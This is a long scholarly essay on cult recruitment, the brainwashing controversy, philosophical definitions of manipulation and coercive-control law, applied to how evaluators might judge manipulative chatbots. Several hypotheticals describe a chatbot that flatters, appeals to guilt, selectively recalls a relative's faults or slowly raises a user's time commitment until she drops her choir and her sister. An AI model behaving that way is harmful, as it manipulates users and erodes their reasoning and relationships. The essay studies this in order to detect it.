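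Galanter's study, *Psychological Induction into the Large-Group* (1980), came closer to measuring the process as it happened. He gave questionnaires to 104 guests at the church's American workshops, asking how close they felt to members and to people outside, how far they accepted the church's teachings, and how they felt in general. About seven in ten went home after the first weekend, and nine of the 104 joined. Guests who stayed for the longer workshops but then left had much in common with the joiners, including warm feelings towards the group. The main difference was that they felt closer to people outside it.

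This fits Lofland and Stark's sixth condition, and it suggests that belief alone does not determine who joins. But nine joiners are too few to support much confidence, and guests filled in the forms at the church's own workshops, where they might have hesitated to criticize the lectures. It was important that Galanter asked about belief and attachment separately. If attachment tends to change first, a study of chatbot users that records only their opinions could miss the early part of the process.

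### Observers who changed what they were watching

Other researchers tried to observe groups more closely by posing as believers. The most famous example is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and would rescue her followers by flying saucer. Festinger and his colleagues infiltrated her circle with several paid observers. According to their book, when no saucer came, the committed believers kept their faith and began to seek converts energetically for the first time. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with events. In his account, winning converts would ease that discomfort by making the belief feel true again.

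In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) checked this story against newly unsealed notes in Festinger's papers and UFO magazines of the time. Martin and her followers had been looking for converts for months before December. They planned a book, sent letters to editors, two of which were printed in a magazine, and annoyed the local police by trying to win over high-school students. The psychologists also interpreted similar events differently depending on the date. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell her cemetery plots, and the psychologists treated it as a curiosity. When she lectured an Air Force sergeant for an hour and a half on 18 December, they presented it as an example of the group's recruiting.

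The observers' own behaviour was worse. One, Liz Williams, told the group that she had dreamed of a shining man who saved her from a flood, and Martin took her arrival as independent confirmation of the prophecy. Riecken became "Brother Henry", whom Martin thought spiritually important. On the night the saucers failed to come, he mocked her first explanation and walked out. He told Charles Laughead, one of her chief followers, that he was losing his faith, and Laughead replied passionately that he himself had given up too much to doubt. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin brightened and wrote down a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light.

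Kelly argues that Riecken drove these events, and Riecken wrote in his notes that he "precipitated" a scene in the house. What followed is therefore hard to treat as the natural behaviour of disappointed believers. But Martin had tried one explanation before Riecken walked out, so she may well have found another without him.

The aftermath is less clear than Kelly suggests. The group broke up, and Martin's many later writings do not defend the prophecy. She told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and Laughead wondered whether only their spirits had been lifted. Kelly reads this as giving up the belief, but it could also be a way of preserving it. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* quotes the historian Aaron Gulyas, who thinks Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' belief in UFOs deepened. Gulyas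 also doubts that the study's flaws do much to weaken the idea of cognitive dissonance.

Later studies give better reason to doubt that failed prophecies usually strengthen a group. Researchers watched a Pentecostal group and a Baha'i group after the disasters they predicted did not happen. They did not see the burst of recruiting that Festinger described, and the Baha'i group lost members and enthusiasm. Kelly reviewed the wider literature and found the same selection problem that affects studies of long-standing converts. Scholars are more likely to study groups that survive a failed prophecy, because those that collapse are usually no longer there to visit.

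Barker studied the Unification Church openly, but her presence still affected what she observed. Members could tell her about doubts that they couldn't safely share with one another, because someone might report them to the leaders. Her presence affected her counts of who joined and left less than it affected her interviews, though some members may have left a little sooner because they had voiced their doubts to her.

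## The scholarly dispute over brainwashing

Barker counted how many workshop guests joined the Unification Church, but this kind of data could not show whether they had joined freely. In the 1970s and 1980s, former members raised that question in American courts by suing the groups they had left.

One of them was David Molko, who had recently passed the Pennsylvania bar examination when he arrived in San Francisco in January 1979. *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988), a decision of the Supreme Court of California, recounts his story. Two men at a bus stop invited him to dinner and told him they had no religious connection. That night he rode in a van to Boonville, a farm a few hours north. He heard lectures every day, repeated word for word in a two-day cycle, and a member walked with him even to the bathroom. Twice he said he wanted to go back to the city, and members talked him into staying.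 On his twelfth day of group activity, someone told him that this was the Unification Church. He was angry, but he stayed for weeks of further training, gave the church $6,000 and became a member. Later, as he left the last session of the California bar examination, deprogrammers hired by his parents abducted him. He gave up the church three days later and subsequently sued it.

Margaret Singer, a clinical psychologist in Berkeley, examined Molko and a second former member, Tracy Leal. She concluded that by the time they learned whom they were living with, the church had made them incapable of deciding for themselves. Singer was the best-known defender of the brainwashing theory in court, often alongside Richard Ofshe, a sociologist at the University of California. They argued that groups use systematic techniques of influence, that these techniques impair members' judgement without any force,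 and that members therefore do not freely choose to join or stay.

### Singer's argument and the objections to it

Singer and the psychiatrist Samuel Benson told the court that recruiters manipulated the social influences around a newcomer until he "loses the capacity to exercise his own free will and judgment". They described techniques such as flattery, constant company, prayer, lectures, singing, hikes and discussions that played on guilt.

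In 1987 the American Psychological Association and twenty-three scholars, including Barker and the sociologists Thomas Robbins and James Richardson, submitted a brief against this testimony. They argued that most of the list describes religion in general, and that Singer and Benson had only hinted at how the things listed could overpower anyone. Melton, who also signed the brief, adds in his 1999 history *Brainwashing and the Cults* that critics spoke of thousands of cults but regularly named only five.

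Singer's side reasonably replied that the list leaves out the lying. The California judges contrasted a novice, who knows what a monastery is when she enters it, with someone led into a similar regime by recruiters who give it a false name. Unlike hymns and hikes, hiding the hosts' identity for twelve days is not ordinary. The lying shows that Molko had not agreed to what he was getting into, but it does not show that the lectures had any unusual power over him once he was there.

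The claim about impaired judgement was harder to defend. In a 1979 magazine article, Singer accused cults of using "conditioning techniques that constrict attention, limit personal relationships, and devalue reasoning". A year later she and the psychiatrist Louis West compared these techniques to Mao's and wrote that members became incapable of complex, rational thought.

The psychologist Dick Anthony, her most persistent critic, argued that she claimed the authority of Lifton and Schein, but that her testimony was closer to Edward Hunter's idea of brainwashing, which both men had rejected. Lifton and Schein had studied prisoners, but nobody had locked up Molko. Anthony and Robbins also cite a 1956 review of the Korean War evidence, which concluded that prisoners who really embraced their captors' ideas had already been somewhat sympathetic to those ideas. The American Psychological Association's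 brief cited tests of more than fifty cult members that had found no sign of limited ability to make sound decisions.

Schein's writing supports both sides. He called the coercive element "paramount", yet extended his model to anyone "constrained by physical, social or psychological forces" from leaving. The dispute therefore depends on whether guilt, affection or fear can keep a person from leaving as a locked door does. Leal said she had been free to walk out but had come to believe her family would be damned if she did.

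The ability tests are not decisive either, because someone could reason well about money and still be unable to question one leader. But Singer needed a test that could detect this narrower impairment, and she did not have one. According to Melton, the psychologist Perry London searched fifteen years of literature from 1,400 journals and found no empirical studies that supported her theory. Singer acknowledged the lack of controlled studies.

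The last step, that members do not choose freely, drew the most fundamental objection. Nobody can observe free will, so the signatories proposed to measure coercion by how far a situation narrows what most people do. Most people walk past a healthy beggar who asks for money, but nearly everyone pays a mugger who holds a knife to their throat. Fewer than one in ten workshop guests joined the church, so its methods looked more like begging. Richardson argued that converts were often active seekers, and Barker had found that the guests who seemed most vulnerable tended not to join.

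This measure suits mugging better than fraud. An email scam still cheats the one recipient in a hundred who pays, even if everyone else can simply delete it. The signatories partly conceded the point. They accepted that the workshops might be coercive for some identifiable kind of person, but complained that Singer and Benson had not tried to identify who that was. They added that people who wanted a religious life might have good reasons to accept it.

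Melton thinks Singer effectively had two theories. Her articles could be read as saying that cults influence their members as other groups do, but more strongly. In court she made the stronger claim that cults overrode free will, which Melton thinks the former members' lawyers needed to win millions of dollars. He had taken sides by then, but he was not the only source for this difference, since Anthony had compared Singer's publications with her testimony.

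### What the American Psychological Association rejected

In 1983 the association set up a task force on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion and control, with Singer as chair. She chose several of its members, including West and the psychologist Michael Langone, an executive of the American Family Foundation, which warned the public about cults. The task force was still working on its report when the association signed the brief against Singer's testimony in early 1987. The task force's supporters objected that the association should not prejudge its own committee's findings, and in March the association asked the court to remove its name from the brief. It later said its reasons were procedural and it had never rejected the brief as inaccurate.

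In a memo of 11 May, *Final Report of the Task Force* (1987), the American Psychological Association's Board of Social and Ethical Responsibility for Psychology told the task force's members that it could not accept their report. Two outside experts and two board members had reviewed the report and independently found significant deficiencies. The board wrote that the report lacked "the scientific rigor and evenhanded critical approach" required for the association's approval, and warned the members not to imply that they had that approval. It also said it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue.

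The board therefore rejected a report and the quality of its science, but it did not declare that brainwashing in cults was impossible or that every theory of it was unscientific. People on both sides have overstated the association's position. *Mind Control in New Religious Movements* quotes a 1997 article in which the Italian sociologist Massimo Introvigne wrote that the association had "officially stated" that theories of brainwashing were not scientific when applied to religious movements. On the other side, lawyers who wanted Singer to testify in a later case argued that the association had repudiated the brief's criticisms by withdrawing from it, but the judge found that it had not.

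### What the courts decided

In Molko's case, the church conceded for the sake of argument that its recruiters had lied. It argued that Molko and Leal knew the truth before they formally joined, so they could not have joined because of the lies. Molko and Leal answered that by then the church had left them unable to refuse. Their fraud claim therefore depended on brainwashing to connect the lie at the bus stop with their decision to join some weeks later.

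The lower courts had dismissed the claim. In October 1988 the state's Supreme Court revived it by six votes to one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Church Can Be Sued on Recruiting*. The majority noted that experts disagreed about whether brainwashing was real, said that it did not need to resolve the controversy, and left it to a jury to decide what had happened to Molko and Leal. It also described Lifton and Schein as having found brainwashing "remarkably effective", which is hard to reconcile with how few lasting converts they found.

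The court dismissed Leal's separate claim of false imprisonment because she had not feared physical force, and it held that the constitution protects threats of divine punishment as religious speech. The dissenting opinion in *Leal v. Holy Spirit Ass'n for Unification of World Christianity*, the same case under its other plaintiff's name, would have dismissed the fraud claim as well, on the ground that indoctrinating people by persuasion without force is lawful. The parties then settled, so no jury decided whether the church had brainwashed anyone.

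An appeal court soon made such claims harder to win. A jury had awarded $32.5 million to Robin George and her mother, who said the Hare Krishna movement had brainwashed Robin as a teenager. The trial judge had cut the award to $9.7 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Krishnas Did Not Brainwash Cypress Girl, Court Rules* reports that, on appeal, Robin's brainwashing claim could succeed only if she showed that she had been physically restrained.

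The best-known ruling came in a criminal case, *United States v. Fishman* (United States District Court, N.D. California, 1990). Prosecutors had charged Steven Fishman with eleven counts of mail fraud for extracting settlement money from shareholder lawsuits. He pleaded insanity and said the Church of Scientology had brainwashed him. To decide whether Singer and Ofshe could testify, Judge Jensen applied the *Frye* test, under which a scientific theory must be generally accepted in its field before a jury may hear it.

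The two sides had submitted about the same number of statements from reputable experts. Jensen gave more weight to the professional associations, neither of which had endorsed Singer and Ofshe's views. The American Sociological Association had also signed a brief against them, then withdrawn after members protested. Jensen dated the psychologists' rejection of Singer's report to October 1988, seventeen months after the board's memo, and did not mention that the board had declined to take a position.

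Jensen excluded Ofshe's testimony entirely. Singer could describe her examination of Fishman, give an opinion on his sanity, and repeat what he had told her about Scientology, but she could not base her opinion on thought reform. Jensen wrote that the evidence showed, at best, that experts "disagree as to whether or not there is agreement". Fishman's lawyers had to prove that the theory was generally accepted, so this disagreement was enough to keep it from the jury.

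### Zablocki's theory of exit costs

The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki accepted that Anthony had discredited the claim that cults take away free will. He thought brainwashing might still be a real process, and in 2001 he published a theory of it in *Misunderstanding Cults*, which he edited with Robbins. Zablocki (2005) reprints the theory with his defence of it.

For Zablocki, brainwashing is something a group with a revered leader does to its existing members. Its purpose is to produce "deployable agents", members who keep obeying when nobody is watching them. He offers no hypothesis about recruitment and assumes that such groups can attract people easily enough by ordinary means.

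The process has three phases. First, the group strips away the member's old convictions and relationships. Then she comes to rely on the group for beliefs and comfort. Finally, she goes through a symbolic death and rebirth, after which the new convictions feel like her own. Throughout, the group alternates harshness with kindness and demands repeated confessions. She becomes more willing to accept whatever the leader teaches next, and her self-esteem comes to depend on belonging.

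These changes raise her exit costs, meaning what she would lose, or fears she would lose, by leaving. Zablocki proposes measuring them by the size of the bribe needed to get her to leave. A member who would leave for $1,000 has lower exit costs than one who would need $1,000,000. Suppose a woman has spent six years in a commune where all her friends live, and believes that those who leave are damned. She may be unable to face leaving even if she has begun to doubt the leader. Zablocki thinks leaving is still possible, and compares it to giving up an addiction, which is hard but which people do.

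| | Singer's court testimony | Zablocki's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Who is affected | Recruits as well as members | Existing members |
| What the process produces | Loss of free will | Uncritical obedience and high exit costs |
| Why people stay | They can no longer decide for themselves | Leaving seems unbearable |
| What would count against it | Unclear, since nobody can observe free will | Members stop obeying once the process ends |

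The theory has twelve hypotheses, some of them economic. If members obey even when no one is watching, the group should need less surveillance, and this should save more resources than the programme uses. Zablocki says it would count against the theory if members obeyed only while they were going through the programme.

Barker's figures are weak evidence against this version, because nearly all her workshop guests left before anyone could have put them through such a process. But exit costs are an ambiguous measure. A happily married man might refuse a million dollars to leave his wife and panic at the thought of losing her, but that wouldn't show that she had brainwashed him. A researcher would have to show that the group's programme had raised members' exit costs, ideally by measuring them before and after the programme and comparing the change with that in members who had not gone through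 it. Even then, any difference might arise because the most devoted members had volunteered for the programme.

Anthony's 103-page critique appeared in the same book. As Zablocki quotes him, Anthony argued that the theory was the old CIA model of brainwashing, described differently. He said it still assumed that members were not acting voluntarily, and that "tactical ambiguity" obscured this assumption. He also argued that the theory contradicted itself and could not be tested.

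Zablocki split the critique into ninety-eight propositions and asked whether each one disputed his theory, was relevant to it and was correct. By his count, none passed all three tests. Forty-three did not dispute anything. Another twenty-seven were relevant challenges that he judged false, and five were correct but irrelevant. About a third of the ninety-eight concerned free will, which he said was no part of his theory. When he wrote that a member was not "free" to leave, he meant, as an economist might, that the member would lose something by leaving.

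Zablocki is right about free will, since none of the twelve hypotheses depends on it. His score of zero out of ninety-eight is less impressive, because he was judging criticism of his own work and an argument can lose its force when each sentence is judged separately. To argue that the new theory repeated the old one, Anthony had to describe both, and those descriptions don't dispute anything on their own.

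Some of his complaints also hold up when checked against the theory. Zablocki denied that the theory was about transforming people's views of the world, but in his third hypothesis members shed their old convictions. He called disorientation a temporary by-product of stress, yet the same hypothesis involves a "traumatic exhaustion" of the habit of rational scrutiny. This is closer to Singer's impaired judgement than Zablocki allowed, though it is not the same as losing one's will.

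### What former members say afterwards

Much of Singer's evidence about the church came from interviews with 260 former members. According to the American Psychological Association's brief, deprogrammers had forcibly removed most of the people she and Benson interviewed, as they had Molko and Leal. The brief's signatories cited several studies that compared former members who had been forcibly removed with those who had left on their own.

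Trudy Solomon surveyed 100 former members of the Unification Church. Their opinion of the church depended on whether they had left voluntarily and on how much contact they then had with the anti-cult movement, the network of parents, deprogrammers and professionals who opposed the Unification Church and similar groups. Those who had more contact had a worse opinion. James Lewis surveyed 154 former members of various groups, including 42 from the Unification Church. Most of those whom deprogrammers had removed said that coercive persuasion had made them join. Stuart Wright interviewed people who had left controversial groups voluntarily, and almost none of them said this.

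Lewis and David Bromley later asked three groups of former members about psychological symptoms: those who had left without counselling, those who had accepted counselling from the anti-cult movement, and those whom deprogrammers had taken by force. Those who had accepted counselling reported more symptoms than those who had left without it, and those taken by force reported far more than either group.

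The usual explanation is that deprogrammers taught people to say they had been brainwashed. This is plausible, because Singer herself had testified that explaining mind control was a central part of deprogramming. Richardson and two colleagues noted that claiming to have been brainwashed also relieved former members of blame for what they had done. Being kidnapped for deprogramming could also cause distress in itself.

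There are other possible explanations. Parents paid deprogrammers to fetch children who would not come home, so these may have been the members over whom the group had the strongest hold, since others had been able to leave on their own. A deprogrammer might also have told a member true things about how the church had recruited her, and she might have been right to change her mind. People were not randomly assigned to be deprogrammed or to leave on their own, so the surveys cannot separate these explanations.

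A sample of former members can mislead if too many of them were deprogrammed. Melton estimates that 10 to 15 per cent of former members had left through deprogramming or become associated with the anti-cult movement. To use invented figures, suppose that deprogrammers removed 100 of 1,000 former members, and that 80 per cent of those 100 say they were brainwashed, against 5 per cent of the rest. About one in eight of all the former members would then make the claim, but a therapist whose clients were nine-tenths deprogrammed would hear it from nearly three in four.

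The same problem would arise if researchers asked people whether a chatbot had manipulated them. A man who stopped using it after joining a support group for people harmed by AI may give a different answer from a man who lost interest, even if their conversations with it were similar. Researchers would need to know how each man stopped and whom he has talked to since.

Former members can still be good witnesses to events. Molko said that recruiters had denied any religious connection, and the church did not dispute that they had misrepresented themselves. He was in a poor position to judge whether the church's lectures had taken away his ability to leave, because that is a claim about causes. A chatbot user may likewise remember correctly that the chatbot told him his sister was lying, but be wrong about whether that is why he stopped speaking to her.

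### Where the dispute stands

Most scholars of religion reject brainwashing as an explanation of why people join religious movements. Introvigne, one of the concept's leading opponents, reports in *Brainwashing* (2022) that American courts reject it too, although the idea thrives in popular culture and some European countries have passed laws against brainwashing. *Contemporary Uses of the Brainwashing Concept 2000 to Mid 2007* (2008), published in a journal of cult studies, notes that some academics, lawyers and former members still find the concept very useful. It adds that the movements themselves have an interest in discrediting the concept, and that scholars on both sides have reputations at stake.

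The argument has recently moved to criminal courts in Argentina. Religion Watch's *Brainwashing’s second act still targeting religion* (2026) summarizes Introvigne's account of prosecutors there who treated voluntary work in religious communities as forced labour obtained by psychological coercion. He writes that when members denied being victims, prosecutors took the denial as evidence of manipulation. Courts have rejected some of these accusations, and others are pending.

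Introvigne is describing his opponents, but the danger he describes is real. If a member's complaint and her denial both count as evidence that she was manipulated, nothing she says can count against the theory. Sceptics can make the same mistake by dismissing everyone who complains as coached by deprogrammers.

The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Langone, who served on Singer's task force, accepted in an article he co-wrote in 1998 that a group called a cult need not practise thought reform, and that the same group might do so in one place and not in another. Zablocki thought that free will had no place in a scientific theory. Among the sceptics, Anthony and Robbins agree that some movements are authoritarian and have manipulative leaders. The psychologist Newton Malony, who signed the brief, said in lectures in 1996 that nobody makes choices free of other people's influence.

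Scholars still disagree about whether some groups do anything to their members that differs in kind from the ordinary ways people become devoted to a cause. Zablocki thought some do, and that researchers could measure it. Anthony and Robbins see the conflict over cults as largely about values, with one side treating intense religious experience as a symptom and the other as a discovery.

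## When influence counts as manipulation

The brainwashing dispute was more about the lectures, constant company and affection that David Molko experienced than about the lie recruiters first told him. An evaluator who reads months of chat logs similarly has to judge whether flattery, repetition and appeals to guilt are manipulative. The provisional definition of manipulation, as influence that bypasses or weakens reasoning, does not settle these cases, because people disagree about what weakens reasoning.

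### Four accounts of manipulation

Philosophers agree more about examples of manipulation than about its definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) starts with ten tactics a man might use to change a woman's mind, such as nagging, exaggeration, guilt trips and making her doubt her own judgement. Most people would call nearly all of them manipulative, but it is hard to find a feature they share.

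The proposal that manipulation bypasses reason is either too narrow or too broad, depending on how it is read. Read strictly, it covers only changes in which the person's thinking plays no part, as would be true of subliminal advertising if it worked as well as people imagine. This excludes all ten tactics, since even someone who gives in to a guilt trip has usually thought about it. But if every non-rational influence counts, then a shocking photograph on a cigarette packet is manipulative, and so is wearing a suit to an interview. Massimo Renzo suggests instead that manipulators exploit people's ability to act on reasons and make them use it badly. His account is close to the provisional definition, but it leaves open whether the relevant reasons are the ones a person thinks she has or the ones she really has.

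Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery, in which someone tries to induce a faulty belief, emotion or focus of attention in another person. A belief is faulty if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that hardly matters to the choice. Lying is therefore only one form of manipulation. Even *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a critique of this account, describes it as the most influential one. Supporters of the account disagree about whether the mental state must really be faulty or the manipulator need only think it is. It is also hard to explain nagging as manipulation on this account, because nagging need not mislead anyone.

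*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The influence is covert if people are unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying. By this standard a nutrition label is not manipulative, but a canteen that puts the salad at eye level may be. An obvious objection is that nagging can seem manipulative even though people usually notice it. Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt trips are mostly failed attempts at hidden ones, so the person is being manipulative but has not manipulated anybody. This seems an odd conclusion when the guilt trip works.

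Other philosophers think that pressure can be manipulative even when it is too weak to be coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who isn't convinced he should take a drug but takes it because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. He could say no, but it would be awkward. Most people who hold this view accept that trickery is manipulative too. In 2025 Noggle tried to unite trickery and pressure by arguing that when pressure works, it also gets people to make a mistake, because they act against their own better judgement.

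The table applies the four accounts to five cases that share some features with cults.

| Case | Bypassing reason | Trickery | Hidden influence | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A monastery that explains its rule before anyone joins | Partly, because chanting, silence and short nights affect people without argument | Only if its teachings are false, or the abbot thinks they are | No | Yes, if a monk fears damnation for leaving |
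| A twelve-step group for alcoholics | Partly, because slogans cut short a member's debate about having a drink | Only if members exaggerate the danger | No, because the steps are printed | Yes, if he dreads admitting a relapse |
| Basic military training | Yes, because drill makes obedience automatic | Yes, if the sergeant's rage is an act | Mostly not, because recruits expect it | Yes, and coercion if leaving is a crime |
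| Psychotherapy for a fear of spiders | Yes, because repeated exposure to spiders reduces the fear without argument | No, because it corrects an excessive fear | No, if the therapist explains the method | A little, if the patient wants to please |
| A friend talking someone out of a cult | No, if she relies on evidence | Only if she exaggerates | Yes, if she disguises a planned intervention as a casual lunch | Yes, if she threatens to end the friendship |

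All five cases could involve some pressure, so pressure alone cannot separate good influence from bad. If manipulation means trickery, the verdict on the monastery depends on whether its theology is true, or on whether the abbot believes it. The sincerity test is especially hard to apply to chatbots, because it is unclear whether a language model thinks that anything it writes is false. Defining manipulation as hidden influence does separate the monastery from the farm where Molko stayed, but it would not cover a group that bullied its members openly. Defining it as bypassing reason would most clearly count the therapy as manipulation, even though the patient has asked for it and it may do him a lot of good.

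None of the accounts works alone. Anne Barnhill argues that, in practice, agreeing on a definition often matters less than identifying the feature that makes an influence look manipulative and asking whether that feature is a problem. An evaluator reading a chat log can note that a reply contains a false claim or a threat of disappointment without first deciding which account is right.

### Process harm and outcome harm

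Manipulation can be objectionable because of its method or because it leaves the person worse off. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) calls these process harm and outcome harm. Every attempt at manipulation causes process harm under the paper's definition, because it disrespects the person's reasoning. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does, and the change is bad for them.

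Suppose a chatbot tells the man who suspects his brother over the will that a loving son would fight for his mother's memory. If he ignores this, there is process harm but no outcome harm. Suppose another chatbot explains the law to him fairly, and he sues, loses and spends his savings on lawyers. The outcome is bad, but the chatbot has not manipulated him. An evaluation based only on outcomes would fail the second chatbot and pass the first. An evaluation based only on methods would not distinguish a guilt trip that he ignored from one that split his family.

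The brainwashing dispute often confused whether a recruiting method was wrong with whether it worked. Lying to Molko was wrong regardless of the result, and Barker's figures on how few guests joined the Unification Church don't change that, because they measure only outcomes.

Researchers have practical reasons to measure both. Before a company releases a model, they can observe its behaviour fairly reliably, but they cannot ethically run an experiment that causes serious harm. Akbulut and colleagues therefore used small changes in people's beliefs and behaviour as a stand-in for outcome harm. They also hoped that manipulative moves might predict these changes, but found no consistent link between how often a model used such moves and how much people changed.

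Philosophers disagree about whether an objectionable process is always a harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, so a friend manipulates her into staying away. Most of us would think the friend did the right thing, but that it would have been better to manage without manipulation. This suggests that the method can count against an act even when the result is good. Sarah Buss is less troubled by manipulation because she thinks it usually leaves people to make their own choices and is often benign, as in courtship. Shlomo Cohen thinks it is not typically bad, because so much of it eases awkwardness between people. If they are right, a simple count of manipulative moves could make a tactful chatbot look worse than it is.

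### Whether manipulation requires intent

Susser and colleagues' definition requires someone to intend the influence, but a chatbot may flatter its users without anyone at the company intending it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's replies, and training makes the highly rated kinds more common. If people give higher ratings to replies that agree with them, the model learns to agree. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* mention such training as one way a system could learn manipulative techniques, along with training data that contains many examples of them.

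There are good reasons to count influence as manipulation only if it is intended. A week of rain may make a man gloomy enough to sell his shares, but the rain has not manipulated him, and a definition that doesn't require intent needs some other way to exclude such accidents. The word "manipulation" also implies blame, and it seems unfair to blame someone for an effect they neither wanted nor foresaw.

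People can manipulate each other without meaning to. Kate Manne imagines Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan unconsciously wants them to feel guilty, and they do, but she would sincerely deny that this was her aim. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only want their own way and be reckless about how they get it. Michael Klenk argues that manipulators disregard whether their methods show people any good reason to do what the manipulators want. His account could apply to a company that trains a chatbot to keep people talking and never checks how the chatbot does it.

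Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, take a similar view of responsibility. They accept that a model can behave manipulatively without any designer intending it. But some chatbot platforms show manipulative patterns that others do not, which suggests that design choices often cause them.

It is simplest for evaluators to judge the chatbot's conduct first and the company's blame later. If training has reinforced flattery because people respond to it, the chatbot flatters people because of the effect on them, and researchers can look for this without knowing anyone's intentions. For instance, they could have simulated users say they are about to leave and see whether the chatbot appeals to guilt more often. How far the company is to blame would then depend on what it knew and what it did about it.

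### When no single turn is manipulative

Suppose a woman is willing to spend up to two more hours a week with a companion chatbot, but would refuse a larger increase. Every two weeks, the chatbot openly asks for two more hours a week, and she agrees. After ten requests, she spends twenty hours a week with it and has given up her choir and her Sunday lunches with her sister. She would have refused if it had asked for twenty hours at the start.

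Agreeing to every step does not mean she has agreed to the whole, because she compares each request with her current week rather than with her life before she started. The early steps also make the later ones easier to accept. By the eighth request, for example, she hardly speaks to her sister, who might have objected to it.

Small steps alone are not manipulative. A running course for beginners also asks for a little more each week, and many who finish it would have refused to run five kilometres on the first day. But they knew the goal when they signed up. Each request to the woman is open, but she does not know where the requests are leading, and they work only because she does not know. This fits Alan Strudler's description of manipulation as changing someone's behaviour through a chain of events that has its effect "only because the person is unaware of that chain".

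True statements can mislead in a similar way. On sixty evenings in a row, a chatbot might accurately recall something selfish that the man's brother once did, and never mention the years his brother spent looking after their mother. Every reply would be true, but the man would end up with a false picture of his brother. The EU's Court of Justice has accepted a version of this point in consumer law, where accurate information can mislead because of how a trader presents it.

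Some people will object that the woman is an adult who said yes ten times. Many good marriages and careers also develop by small, unplanned steps, and it would be condescending to call them all manipulation. This objection is fair if she could see the pattern and still wanted to continue. A harder objection is that the chatbot may have had no plan. If nobody knew at the first request that there would be a tenth, nobody was hiding it from her. But a company with millions of users may know from its records where such conversations tend to lead. If it does and doesn't tell her, it is hiding something that would probably affect her decision.

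So a sequence can be manipulative even when each turn is acceptable. Reviewers who graded each of the ten requests without seeing the others would probably pass them all.

### Whether the person would have agreed at the start

One possible test is whether the person would have agreed to the whole process if she had seen it at the start. Most novices, recruits and therapy patients would have, since they knew roughly what they were joining. Molko probably would not have, given how angry he was when he learned whose farm he was on, and the woman with the chatbot would have refused.

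This test wrongly counts some education as manipulation. A student who believes that the Earth is six thousand years old enrols in a geology course, and three years later she no longer believes it. She might well have stayed away if she had known this would happen, but her lecturers only showed her rocks and explained the evidence. Falling in love is another counterexample. A widower who has sworn never to remarry might refuse to meet a woman if he knew that he would marry her within two years, but she does not manipulate him by being good company.

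It helps to ask whether the person would have agreed to the methods, regardless of the outcome. The student would have agreed to lectures, field trips and open argument, and the widower to dinner with someone who was honest with him. The woman would probably have refused a series of requests that grew too slowly for her to notice what she was losing.

The revised test is still too lenient in some cases. The man who suspects his brother might agree in advance to a chatbot that always takes his side. His agreement would not make its replies any better for his reasoning, so an evaluator would still have to consider whether the replies harmed him. The test has a different problem with children raised in a religious movement, because they have no earlier outlook from which to judge it.

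It is also hard to find out what someone would have agreed to. If researchers ask her at the end, the path may have already changed her answer, as it may for current and former members of a religious movement. They could instead describe the path to people who resemble her as she was at the start, and ask whether they would accept it. If nine in ten refused, that would be a good reason to examine the conversations more closely, though it would not prove that the chatbot had manipulated her.

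### Laws that look at a course of conduct

English courts have long been able to examine a relationship as a whole. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman had joined an Anglican sisterhood and given it most of her property. The sisterhood's rule forbade her to ask outsiders for advice without her superior's permission. The Court of Appeal held that she had made the gifts under undue influence, though it did not find that the superior had deceived her. She could have recovered what was left of the gifts, but she lost because she waited about six years after leaving to claim them.

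Under the modern doctrine, a court can presume undue influence if someone made a gift to a person they trusted, or a bargain with them, and the transaction calls for explanation. The trusted person then has to show that the other decided freely, often with proof of independent advice. No one has to identify when persuasion became improper. Evaluators could similarly check whether a chatbot encourages users to talk to someone else before a major decision or discourages them from doing so.

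Criminal laws on coercive control also deal with patterns of behaviour. In England and Wales, the Serious Crime Act 2015 made it an offence to control or coerce a partner or relative repeatedly or continuously. The behaviour must have a serious effect on the victim, and the accused must have known or been in a position to know that it would. The individual acts need not be crimes. New South Wales, Queensland and South Australia have a separate offence of coercive control against intimate partners, according to The Daily Aus' *Victorian inquiry report leaks details of cult survivors*.

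The Australian state of Victoria is considering whether to go further and cover groups. The Parliament of Victoria's *Inquiry into the recruitment methods and impacts of cults* (2026) reported in July after receiving 291 submissions, and focused on what groups do rather than what they believe. Gladman (2026), in *RSA welcomes recommendations from parliamentary inquiry into coercive control in cults*, reports that the committee wants the state's law reform body to review ways of criminalising group-based coercion. The target date for such laws is 2029, but the parliament that held the inquiry expired in November 2026. AAP's *Christians push back on very dangerous cult laws* reports that Christian leaders warned during the hearings that such laws could affect legitimate religious groups. They would be right if the law could not distinguish a cult from a strict monastery.

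France has gone further than Victoria. Since 2001, French law has punished people who exploit someone's psychological subjection. A law of May 2024 also made it a crime to put or keep someone in that state through serious or repeated pressure, or through techniques likely to impair their judgement, if the subjection seriously damages their health or leads them to do something seriously harmful to themselves. The part about techniques raises the same difficulty Margaret Singer had in court, because somebody has to show that a particular technique impairs judgement.

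The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws that deals specifically with AI. Article 5 prohibits a system if it meets all of the following conditions:

- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People therefore make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
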